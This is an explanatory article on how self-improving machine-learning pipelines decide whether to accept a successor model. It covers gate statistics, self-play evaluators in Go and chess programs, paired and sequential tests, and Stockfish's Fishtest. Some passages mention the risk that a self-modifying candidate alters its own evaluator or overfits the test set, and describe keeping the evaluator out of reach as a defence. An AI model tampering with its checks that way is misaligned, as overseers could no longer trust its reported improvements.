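# How self-improving machine learning pipelines decide whether to accept a successor model

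## What an acceptance gate is

A self-improving machine learning system repeatedly produces a new version of itself, or of some part of itself, and sometimes replaces the old version with it. The new version can come from more training, a search over settings, or a language model that rewrites its own instructions. None of these methods reliably improves the system. More training can damage old skills, and a rewritten prompt can be worse than the one before. The system therefore needs a rule, called an acceptance gate, for deciding which new versions to keep.

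In each round, a *proposer* generates a *candidate* to replace the version now in use, called the *incumbent*. The incumbent and the candidate both attempt a set of test tasks. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent; otherwise, the old incumbent stays. The proposer builds on whichever version is kept, so each decision also affects which candidates it produces later.

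Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write $J$ for a version's average score over every task it might face, including the randomness in its own answers. A candidate is truly better if its $J$ is higher than the incumbent's. Nobody can observe $J$ directly, so the gate relies on an estimate from a finite test. Most of the difficulty in designing gates comes from the difference between that estimate and $J$.

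### One round with numbers

Suppose the incumbent answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly and the candidate answers 63. The simplest gate, *keep-if-better*, accepts any candidate with a higher measured score, so it accepts this one.

But a lead of three questions in a hundred is weak evidence that the second model is better. If two models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, the number each gets right out of 100 has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 4.9$. If the two scores vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.9. The second model will then lead by three or more about 36% of the time.

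*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this noise. One is the choice of questions, since a different but equally fair hundred might have suited the incumbent better. The other is the model, which can answer the same question differently on different tries. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, the scores from two runs of one model on the same test sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

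This doesn't mean the candidate is worse, and its score of 63 would make it the sensible choice if nothing else were known. But the people running a gate usually also know that most proposals don't help. Suppose one candidate in ten is truly five points better than the incumbent and the other nine are equal to it. Keep-if-better accepts about 74% of the better candidates and 47% of the equal ones. Because there are nine times as many equal candidates, roughly 85% of those it accepts are no improvement.

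The problem also occurs in real loops, though these vary. Gao and colleagues ran keep-if-better on agents built from two language models, using two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior.

### The two errors

A gate can accept a candidate that is not truly better, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject one that is, which is a *missed improvement*. With a fixed amount of testing, making one error less likely tends to make the other more likely. The table continues the invented example, with 100 questions and an incumbent whose true score is 60%.

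| Gate | Chance of accepting an equal candidate | Chance of accepting a candidate 5 points better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 47% | 74% |
| Accept only if ahead by 10 or more | 9% | 26% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% |

The middle gate rejects most of the successors that are not real improvements, but it also rejects three quarters of those that are. The bottom gate makes no false acceptances because it rejects every successor, so the system never changes.

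Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured that last case in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, using a problem small enough that they knew every right answer. Their system was a numerical integration routine, and each candidate changed how finely it divided the interval. The score was the share of 36 functions it integrated to within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. Rejecting every candidate left the score at its starting value of 47.22%. A gate that accepted any candidate ahead after eight comparisons made at least one false acceptance in 76.50% of trials, but its final score still averaged 75.82%. A gate that also required a statistical test made no false acceptances and finished at 77.66%, but it used about nine times as many comparisons.

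On this problem, refusing every proposal lowered the score by thirty points, while a sloppy gate lowered it by only two. This counts against the idea that a gate should above all be strict, but here a later proposal could undo a bad setting. When a model is in public use, a bad update has already reached users by the time anyone reverses it.

### Checkpoints, procedures and scaffolds

A candidate can be any of several quite different objects, and the evidence needed to justify adopting it differs with the object.

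A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It doesn't change once saved, so fresh test questions are the right evidence about it. A *training procedure* is the recipe for producing checkpoints, including the data, the learning rate (how large a step training takes at each update), and the number of passes over the data. Running the same procedure twice with different random seeds produces two different checkpoints, so evidence about a procedure has to come from repeated training runs.

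Wu and colleagues give the example of a loop that lowers the learning rate, trains a branch from the current checkpoint and gets higher accuracy. Tests on fresh images can justify installing that checkpoint, but they can't show that lowering the learning rate will give higher accuracy the next time someone does it. Testing the procedure takes far more computing, because each paired observation requires training two branches. In the group's run with an image classifier, training one branch took about 23 minutes, while 25,000 paired comparisons between two checkpoints took about half a minute.

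*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes three levels of improvement: a system that acts better, a procedure that teaches better, and, above both, an improver that turns records of failure into better procedures. Its framework compares two procedures by starting them from the same learner and giving them the same budget, so that neither looks better merely because it began with a stronger model or trained for longer.

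The third kind of object is the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. A well-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that edits its own code but uses a frozen language model. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Unlike the simple loop, which holds a single incumbent, it keeps an archive of working variants and branches from many of them.

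Here the candidate also proposes the next successor. Zhang and colleagues treat a higher coding score as evidence that an agent is better at editing itself too, because self-editing is a coding task. They flag this as a key assumption. It is reasonable, but a benchmark of bug fixes does not test it directly. A direct test would give the old and new agents the same starting code and compare the quality of their revisions.

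### Elo ratings

Programs that play games have no answer key to score against. They have opponents, and the usual measure of their strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player gets a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. For players rated $a$ and $b$, the first player's expected score is

$$E(a,b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(b-a)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, a lead of 200 about 0.76, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, as *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) derives from the formula. After a game, a player's rating moves by $K \times (\text{actual score} - \text{expected score})$, where $K$ is a constant that sets how fast ratings react. With $K = 32$, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 24 points. *Elo Uncovered* (2023)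 applies the same formula to match-ups between language models.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a rating difference from match results. A candidate that wins 55 of 100 games against the incumbent, with no draws, has a measured lead of about 35 points. One standard deviation is again five games, which gives a range of zero to about 70 points. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a match of this kind as its gate.

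Elo has two limits that matter for gates. A rating only has meaning within the pool of players that produced it. Elo ratings also place all players on a single scale, so they cannot predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when that happens.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest gate anyone has proposed uses no test items at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works through pairs, each made of a possible rewrite and a possible proof, until it finds a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

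$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the machine's complete internal state at time $t_1$, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of its surroundings, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this one bit set as shown". Setting the bit to 1 switches to the rewrite, while 0 leaves the current program running. The function $u$ is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, and it also accounts for the resources used by computation, including the search for proofs.

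This condition is much stronger than it looks because the right-hand side, carrying on as before, includes continuing to search. The machine has to prove that switching now beats waiting for any better rewrite it might find later. A change that helps a little now but rules out a bigger gain later therefore fails the test, while keep-if-better has no comparable safeguard.

To prove this, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and how its environment behaves, with probabilities where the environment is uncertain. If those axioms are true and consistent, it makes no false acceptances as measured by expected reward. However, Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements have no proof. His example of an easy case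 is a small change, doubling the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher, which will usually save more time than it takes to make.

### Why working systems test instead

Most target theorems cannot yet be proved for trained networks, first because the necessary axioms are missing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The outcome depends on how the underlying model was trained, and no one has axioms that describe this dependence. Wu and colleagues add that a proof can handle randomness, since it can include probabilities. But there is still no adequate formal model of the learning system, and no proof about it.

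The proofs people have managed about neural networks are far narrower. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem. In one of their examples of a contest problem, a tool must prove within a time limit that no change below a set size to a given image alters the label an image classifier assigns it. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), formal verifiers that check small networks for backdoors run out of time or give answers too loose to be useful beyond roughly ten million parameters, and language models commonly have billions.

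Verifying a model is even harder when its inputs are text, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs.

AI has become very good at writing formal proofs, which ordinary software can check. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports a step change with the models of late 2025. Proof may well become a practical gate where the requirement is easy to state formally, such as when a rewritten piece of serving code must compute exactly what the old code computed. Donaldson is now working on formally verified software for running language models. But a checker confirms only that a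 proof establishes a given statement, and nobody knows how to write "this model will serve its users better" as a formal statement.

Working systems therefore judge a change by its observed effect on performance. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* proposed this in 2013, noting that the Gödel machine "remains to be implemented". The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher, because the proof has to cover that change too. A system that relies on tests lacks this protection, so Wu and colleagues place the evaluator and its records where no candidate can alter them.

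Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe most existing gates by four settings: a margin on the average score, a tolerance for losses on each kind of task, an anchor against which to measure those losses, and the choice of evaluation data. With the wider choices added, the designer of a gate has to decide:

1. whether to test candidates at all or let every one through;
2. what exactly the candidate is, since a checkpoint, a procedure and a scaffold need different evidence;
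3. how large a measured gain to demand, and over how many tasks or games;
4. how many false acceptances to tolerate over the whole run, which may last hundreds of rounds;
5. how far any single ability may fall, and whether to measure the fall from the incumbent, from the starting version or from the best level so far;
6. which opponents to use when the score comes from matches;
7. whether to reuse test items or draw fresh ones, and how much the proposer may learn about them;
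8. which parts of the test, if any, a candidate is able to change.

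## Self-play systems that test a new network against the old one

The first choice is whether to test candidates at all. Board-game programs are useful for studying this choice because the rules determine who won, and several teams have trained similar programs with and without such a test. These programs learn by *self-play*: a neural network plays games against itself, training adjusts it to predict the moves and results of those games, and the adjusted network plays the next batch. A bad network can harm its successors because they train on its games.

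### AlphaGo Zero's evaluator

The gate that later projects copied, loosened or dropped comes from AlphaGo Zero. This program picks each move with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe three processes that ran at the same time:

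1. The training process drew batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 self-play games and adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
2. The evaluator played each checkpoint against the best player so far, in a match of 400 games. Both sides ran 1,600 search simulations per move and always played the move that the search had visited most. A checkpoint that won more than 55% became the best player, and later checkpoints had to beat it in turn.
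3. The best player, and no other, generated the training data. It played 25,000 games in each iteration, with some randomness in its moves so that the games would differ.

The test was meant to ensure that self-play generated the best data available. Its threshold was 55% rather than 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

In AlphaGo Zero, the evaluator decided only which network played the self-play games. Training continued from the latest weights whether or not a checkpoint had passed. If the evaluator rejected a slightly better checkpoint, the improvement stayed in the weights, and the next checkpoint played the same opponent after another 1,000 steps of training, so a missed improvement was only delayed. When a language model proposes edits to its own instructions, by contrast, a rejected edit is lost unless the model happens to propose it again.

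### What a fixed match can detect

KataGo, a later open-source Go program developed by David Wu, has a much looser gate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that a candidate needs to win only 100 of 200 games. The two rules lead to very different errors, which we can calculate with the binomial distribution.

A candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent wins 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$. Winning more than 55% means winning at least 221 games, about two standard deviations above the average, which happens 2% of the time. If exactly 220 wins also counts as a pass, the figure is 2.6%. Under KataGo's rule, the same candidate passes about 53% of the time because a 100–100 tie is enough.

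| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it also rejects about half of those that are 35 Elo stronger. KataGo's gate accepts most real improvements, but also half of the candidates that are only as strong as the current network. It still detects faults, since a candidate 100 Elo weaker would pass only about once in 30,000 matches.

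These figures are calculated as if the games were independent. AlphaGo Zero's match games had little deliberate randomness, and if many of them followed the same opening, the 400 games provided less evidence than 400 independent games would. Candidates equal in strength to the current network would then pass more than 2% of the time. KataGo varies the rules and board size between gate games, which should make repeats less common.

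AlphaGo Zero's strict threshold delays the promotion of stronger networks. Suppose each checkpoint is 10 Elo stronger than the one before. The first has about a 7% chance of passing the match. If it fails, the second is 20 Elo ahead of the incumbent and has an 18% chance. If the failures continue, the third has a 37% chance and the fourth 60%. On average, the evaluator would promote roughly every third or fourth checkpoint, so the network playing the self-play games would usually be a few thousand training steps out of date. KataGo's rule would pass the first checkpoint about two times in three.

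The computation used directly by gate games is easier to estimate. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 700,000 training steps and therefore about 700 checkpoints. At 400 games each, the gate added 280,000 games to the 4.9 million self-play games at the same search depth, or about 6%. For the 40-day run, with 3.1 million steps and 29 million self-play games, the same calculation gives about 4%. In KataGo's main run, two GPUs (the processors that do most of the computing) ran gate games while 16, and later 24, ran self-play games.

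Testing can take up a much higher share of games when candidates come more often. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a program for the small 9×9 board and tested a new network after every 2,000 self-play games. Each test was a 400-game match with a 55% threshold, so testing added 20% to the number of games. Stopping a match once the result is clear would take fewer games.

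### AlphaZero drops the test

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the evaluator, so a new network no longer had to win a match against the best player so far. It kept a single network, updated it continually, and always generated self-play games with the latest weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It learned chess, shogi and Go, and in Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

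That result is good evidence that a self-play program can reach superhuman strength without a gate, but weak evidence that removing the gate helped. Winning 60 of 100 games is two standard deviations above an even score, so the measured lead of 70 Elo is consistent with a true lead of anywhere from about zero to 150. More importantly, removing the gate was one of many changes. AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large, ran half as many search simulations per self-play move, and no longer used the symmetries of the Go board to multiply its training data. It used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games, but *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that the hardware details published for AlphaGo Zero are too incomplete to compare the total computing the two programs used.

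What AlphaZero certainly gained was simplicity. Every new network can start generating data immediately, and nobody has to build or run the match system.

### What later projects found

Other teams soon rebuilt these programs, some following AlphaGo Zero and others AlphaZero. Leela Zero, the open-source Go program on which Pasqualini and colleagues based theirs, kept the gate, so each new network had to beat the current best in a match to replace it. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own computers from 2017 to 2021.

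Like AlphaZero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo sent every network update to its self-play machines without testing it first. The main run used 2,000 GPUs, generated about 20 million games, and produced a network about 150 Elo stronger than the team's earlier prototype, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. But when Tian and colleagues measured successive networks against other models, their strength varied a great deal, and reducing the learning rate didn't stop this. Between 300,000 and 400,000 training batches, the networks got worse. This decline was visible when each version was rated against a mixture of all the others, but not when ratings came only from matches between neighbouring versions.

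At the end of the run, the team also compared networks in pairs and picked one from 1.29 million batches in, rather than the last one, at 1.5 million. So the project did have a selection step, but it happened only once and had no effect on the training data.

Minigo, another open-source reproduction, had similar swings in strength. Its run log, *Results*, describes a 2018 run of 22 million games and 865 networks in which the variation between successive networks was "really high" and seemed to grow during training. The developers wondered whether the batch size or the number of games per network was responsible, but couldn't tell.

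An earlier Minigo run on the full-size board went worse. Performance improved sharply after a cut in the learning rate, then fell back almost completely and never recovered. The developers eventually restarted from the run's 173rd network, chosen partly for its relatively high performance. An evaluator that keeps the best version makes this kind of selection automatically, whereas the developers made it by hand, weeks later. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator would have kept a good network generating games, but the weights in training could still have deteriorated, because the evaluator never rolls those back.

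The nearest thing to a comparison within one project comes from *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), which reports two training runs of the 9×9 Go program SAI. In the first run, a new network took over after a fixed number of games with no test. In the second, the researchers tried "weak gating". In each generation, they saved ten networks at intervals during training, played each one against the previous generation's network, and promoted whichever did best, even if all ten were worse than the incumbent. They found it unclear whether this improved learning, but it seemed to reduce the swings in strength. They changed the training settings several times during both runs, so the smaller swings could have another cause.

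KataGo's gate is a program that takes new networks from a folder, plays each against the latest accepted one, and moves those that pass into the folder that self-play reads from. According to *Selfplay Training*, KataGo's guide for people who want to train their own networks, the gate is optional and "the whole loop works perfectly fine without it". Leaving it out is faster and uses less computing power. The guide recommends using the gate mainly at the start of a project, to help with debugging and to confirm that the network is getting stronger.

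That fits the pass rates above. A gate that accepts half of all unchanged candidates is poor at choosing between two good networks, but it will catch one that a programming error has ruined. In Minigo's third run, a rewrite of the data-handling code left the network training on what was effectively noise, and the developers found the bug only after they noticed odd value estimates some days into the run. A match against the previous network might have revealed the problem sooner.

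KataGo also makes each candidate a moving average of recent snapshots of the weights before testing it, so a brief disruption in training affects the candidate less. Averaging guards against unstable networks with less computation than playing matches, but it can't detect a lasting fault.

### How far these reports settle the question

None of these results comes from two runs that differed only in the gate. The most suggestive case is KataGo, which had a gate, beat ELF OpenGo's ungated network in three 400-game matches, and used about a fiftieth of the computing. Wu removed six other components or groups of components, one at a time, and found that each contributed to the gain, but did not test the gate this way.

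The evidence on stability is a little better. Two ungated projects reported large swings, SAI reported smaller ones with a weak gate, and the AlphaGo Zero team described its gated training as smooth. A gate plausibly steadies training, but some of the difference may come from what people plot. A chart of only promoted networks will rise steadily however much the rejected ones varied, because each network had to win a match to be promoted.

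The same selection inflates ratings. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini and colleagues report that the generation 56 network had an Elo rating of 4,720 based on the gate's own matches, but about 2,950 after rough calibration against networks of known strength. Each promotion under a 55% rule adds at least 35 points to the rating, whether the candidate won by skill or luck. Beating the last version also doesn't guarantee a similar advantage over earlier ones, since version C can beat B and B can beat A while A beats C. Pasqualini and colleagues used the gate's ratings only to detect when training had stalled, which is a reasonable use, and measured final strength separately.

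A self-play loop should survive a bad update, partly because each network generates only a small share of the training data. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 7,000 self-play games per checkpoint, as Minigo's developers noted. If a loop with the same 500,000-game store publishes one bad network without testing it, that network contributes about 1.4% of the training data before the next one replaces it. The search also corrects many of the network's mistakes, so the recorded moves are better than the network's first choices. The rules determine the winner of each finished game, whatever the network predicted.

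A fault that lasts for many updates is far more dangerous.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a training fault in an earlier version of a chess program. Very long endings produce many noisy positions. To keep these from dominating the training data, the system left late positions out of its main training targets, and it searched them only briefly to save computation. The network therefore never learned to finish won games. More games hit the move limit without a result, the system labelled them with unreliable estimates, and training on those labels made the network worse at finishing games. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit. A match between neighbouring versions could easily miss such a fault, since both would share it.

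### A gate that measured the wrong thing

Braun's project also shows how a gate can be worse than having none. The final version trained from random weights for two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on the chess engine Stockfish 13.

Like AlphaZero, the system makes routine updates without a match between the new network and the old one. After every 500 training steps, it sends the new weights straight to self-play. It does check that the deployed copy makes the same predictions as the trained network. Braun added these checks after the software that loads new weights into the fast playing engine reported success but produced an engine with quite different move preferences. Checking the copy takes far less computation than testing the network's strength.

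The system uses its strength test only for a rarer decision, the switch to a larger network. Training starts with a small network because it plays games quickly. When the small network's progress slows, a larger one starts training on the same stored games while the small one keeps playing. The strength test determines when the larger network takes over.

At first the gate compared training losses, which measure how badly each network predicts the moves and results in the stored games, and favored the lower one. This required no extra computing, since training calculates the loss anyway, whereas matches take computing away from self-play. But the larger candidate had a lower loss partly because it was getting extra training to catch up, and so had made more passes over the same kind of data than the incumbent. The gate promoted it even though it was about 270 Elo weaker than the network it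 replaced. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 17% against the old network.

The candidate correctly passed the copying checks because the deployed engine was a faithful copy of a weaker player. KataGo also compared losses to decide when to switch to a larger network, but its candidates still had to win 100 of 200 games before they could generate data.

Braun replaced the loss comparison with matches against the deployed incumbent. In these paired matches, the two networks play each opening twice with colours reversed, so neither benefits from getting the better side. The candidate must score at least 0.48 in two consecutive matches. A lower score resets the count, and a match that crashes or is cancelled leaves it unchanged.

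The threshold is below one half, so a candidate can pass without being better than the incumbent. That makes sense for a larger network that should keep improving after the smaller one has levelled off. Suppose each match has 100 games and no draws. A candidate equal to the incumbent would pass both matches about 48% of the time, and one that was 35 Elo weaker would pass both about 9% of the time. One that was 270 Elo weaker would have practically no chance.

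Under a rule like this, a candidate only has to roughly match the old network to pass. Switching from the small network to the medium one worked repeatedly. When Braun tried a still larger network, it matched the medium one but didn't clearly surpass it, and a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. The reported player kept the medium size.

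## How much evidence one acceptance needs

AlphaGo Zero used a fixed 400 games for every gate match. A gate can often make a sounder decision with less testing by giving both versions the same test items, which makes each item more informative, and by stopping once the result is clear.

### Counting only the disagreements

In a *paired comparison*, the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same questions, and the gate ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On the rest, the candidate has a win if it alone is right and a loss if the incumbent alone is right. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test, which goes back to a 1947 paper by the psychologist Quinn McNemar, gives the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate did:

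$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of disagreements and $w$ is the number of wins. With five wins and three losses, $p = 93/256 \approx 0.36$, so a candidate only as good as the current model would do at least this well more than a third of the time. With eight wins and no losses, $p = 1/256 \approx 0.004$.

The two overall scores don't show how many disagreements each model won. A candidate that scores 63 against the incumbent's 60 may have won three disagreements and lost none ($p \approx 0.13$), or won 33 and lost 30 ($p \approx 0.40$).

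Pairing helps because questions differ in difficulty. If the two versions are tested on different questions, one may get an easier set. On a shared test, an easy question that both get right or a hard one that both get wrong doesn't change the difference between their scores. Suppose two versions are each 60% accurate, and on a tenth of the questions only one of them is right. Over 100 shared questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1} \approx 3.2$, compared with 6.9 for independent scores.

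Testing both versions on the same questions makes the test much shorter. Suppose the gate should accept an equal candidate 5% of the time and one that is truly five points better 80% of the time. At that rate of disagreement, it needs about 250 questions if both versions answer the same ones, but nearly 1,200 per version if they take separate tests. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions in either case.

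The saving from pairing is largest when the candidate is a small modification of the incumbent, since the two then agree on most questions. Asking each question several times reduces the randomness in a model's own answers, which pairing doesn't, but it takes more compute.

### Stopping early

McNemar's test assumes that the tester chose the number of questions in advance. Suppose the tester instead recalculates $p$ after every disagreement and accepts the candidate as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05. A candidate that is only as good as the current model then has about a 10% chance of passing within the first 20 disagreements, twice the intended rate, and that chance approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

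But a fixed length is wasteful, as a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to statisticians during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts the episode. The standard advice for comparing two weapons was to fire a set number of rounds, say 1,000, when an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred. Abraham Wald's solution was the *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester states two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, and after each result $x_i$ updates a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

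$$\text{LLR} = \sum_i \log \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}$$

Results that are more likely under $H_1$ raise the total, and the others lower it. With both error rates set to 5%, the test accepts $H_1$ when the total reaches $\log(0.95/0.05) = \log 19 \approx 2.94$ and accepts $H_0$ when it falls to $-2.94$. Testing continues while the total is between those bounds.

### Fishtest

The chess engine Stockfish uses this test in Fishtest, a public system that runs games on volunteers' computers. People write most of the proposed changes, so Stockfish is not self-improving in the sense used here. But Fishtest is also used to decide whether to accept each change, and its records show how much testing it takes to detect very small gains reliably.

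According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass one test in short games, where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and then another in games six times as long. Each test compares two hypotheses about how much Elo the change gains. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists these gains as 0 and 2 for the short test, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long test.

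These are points of *normalized* Elo, which accounts for how much results vary, so the number of games a test needs depends on the chosen hypotheses, not on the share of draws or the set of openings. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* also explains that Fishtest analyses games in pairs, with five possible results ranging from two losses to two wins. As in Braun's matches, the two games of a pair share an opening, with colours reversed.

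A change to one of the engine's search shortcuts, adopted in February 2026, shows how this works. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), from a site that tracks Stockfish's development versions, gives the full counts. In the short test the new version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286, a score of 50.22%. Fishtest's calculation is close to

$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N\,(s_1 - s_0)}{\sigma^2}\left(\hat{s} - \frac{s_0 + s_1}{2}\right)$$

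where $N$ is the number of game pairs, $\hat{s}$ the measured score, $s_0$ and $s_1$ the scores expected under the two hypotheses, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a pair's average score. Here $N = 44{,}736$, $s_0 = 0.5$, $s_1 \approx 0.5015$ and $\sigma^2 \approx 0.033$, which gives 2.94, just enough to pass. The long test took another 95,880 games. In both, the measured gain was about 1.5 points of ordinary Elo, a small fraction of the 35 that AlphaGo Zero's gate demanded.

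Calculated from the same counts, $\sigma^2$ would have been about 0.065 if the two games of each pair had been independent, so unpaired testing would have needed nearly twice as many games.

The formula also gives the chance that a change passes, assuming its true gain is the same in short and long games:

| True gain (normalized Elo) | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
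| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | over 99% | 99% | 98% |

A change that adds no strength passes about once in 1,700 attempts, and most changes that add one normalized Elo point fail. In these games, one normalized point equals about half a point of ordinary Elo.

Stockfish uses looser bounds for simplifications, which remove code. The test compares a loss of 1.75 with a gain of 0.25, and a change that makes no difference passes each test about 90% of the time. One simplification passed its short test although it lost 304 more games than it won. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records that this took 517,472 games, because the true difference was close to the midpoint between the hypotheses, where evidence builds up slowest. A change to how the engine shares information between processor threads passed a test in 14,992 games,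 according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025). Fishtest was still using both sets of bounds in August 2026, when one simplification needed 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) shows.

The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the hypotheses. For weaker engines, the Chessprogramming wiki suggests comparing gains of 0 and 10 Elo, which takes roughly a twenty-fifth of the games needed to compare gains of 0 and 2. The wider gap suits weaker engines because large improvements are still easy to find. Most of the improvements left for Stockfish are small, but they add up. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo between version 18 and version 19.

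More testing doesn't help if the test conditions are wrong. In November 2025, a new set of search parameters for Stockfish failed the test at a short time control after 108,320 games, then passed at a long one after 43,272. The developers adopted it anyway, explaining in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) that the benefit grows with thinking time. That seems a sensible exception, since people mostly care how Stockfish plays with more than ten seconds on the clock, but relying on the short test alone would have meant rejecting a real improvement.

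Stopping a test early also often makes the measured gain too high, although this doesn't affect the decision itself. The test tends to stop just after chance has pushed the total past the threshold. The guide to sprtt, a software package for sequential tests, warns against relying on such estimates. Finding out how much a successor improved therefore requires a new measurement.

### Testing by betting

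Few language-model pipelines can run 90,000 comparisons. An agent that rewrites its own prompt may have a selection set of only 40 questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate for this setting that lets the tester stop at any time.

The gate starts each candidate with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate at every disagreement. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

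Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine give $0.5 \times 1.5^9 \approx 19.2$, which is just short, and ten give 28.8. With two losses, it needs eleven wins.

The guarantee follows from the bet being fair. If the two versions are equally good, the stake is as likely to grow by half as to shrink by half, so its average stays at 1. An equal candidate therefore has at most a one-in-twenty chance of its stake ever reaching 20, because with a higher chance, those runs alone would push the average above 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter when testing stops. The chance of wrongly passing an equal candidate is lower in short tests, at about 2% within 20 disagreements, compared with 10% for the repeatedly checked McNemar test.

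The drawback is that the gate requires more evidence than a fixed-length McNemar test. Five wins and no losses would pass that test at the 5% level, but they raise the stake only to 7.6.

Small gains are a more serious problem. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 are exactly the likelihood ratios for a candidate that wins three quarters of its disagreements, compared with one that wins half. PACE is therefore close to a sequential probability ratio test with a large gain as $H_1$, but without the lower bound that would let it reject early. A candidate whose true share of wins is between 50% and about 63% is better than the incumbent, but its stake shrinks in the long run as questions are added. The stake is about 0.5 after 12 wins and 8 losses, and about 0.001 after 120 wins and 80 losses. Betting a fifth of the stake instead of half would fix this case. At the average growth rate, the stake would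 reach 20 after about 150 disagreements, but strong candidates would take longer to pass.

ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time. A run that tests a hundred candidates equal to the current model could accept five of them, and limiting errors over the whole run requires further rules. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are a fair test of this particular candidate. If the proposer has already adapted to the same 40 questions through earlier decisions, a candidate may score higher on them without being better on others. The proof doesn't cover this possibility, which ZayxShawn treats as a matter for experiment.

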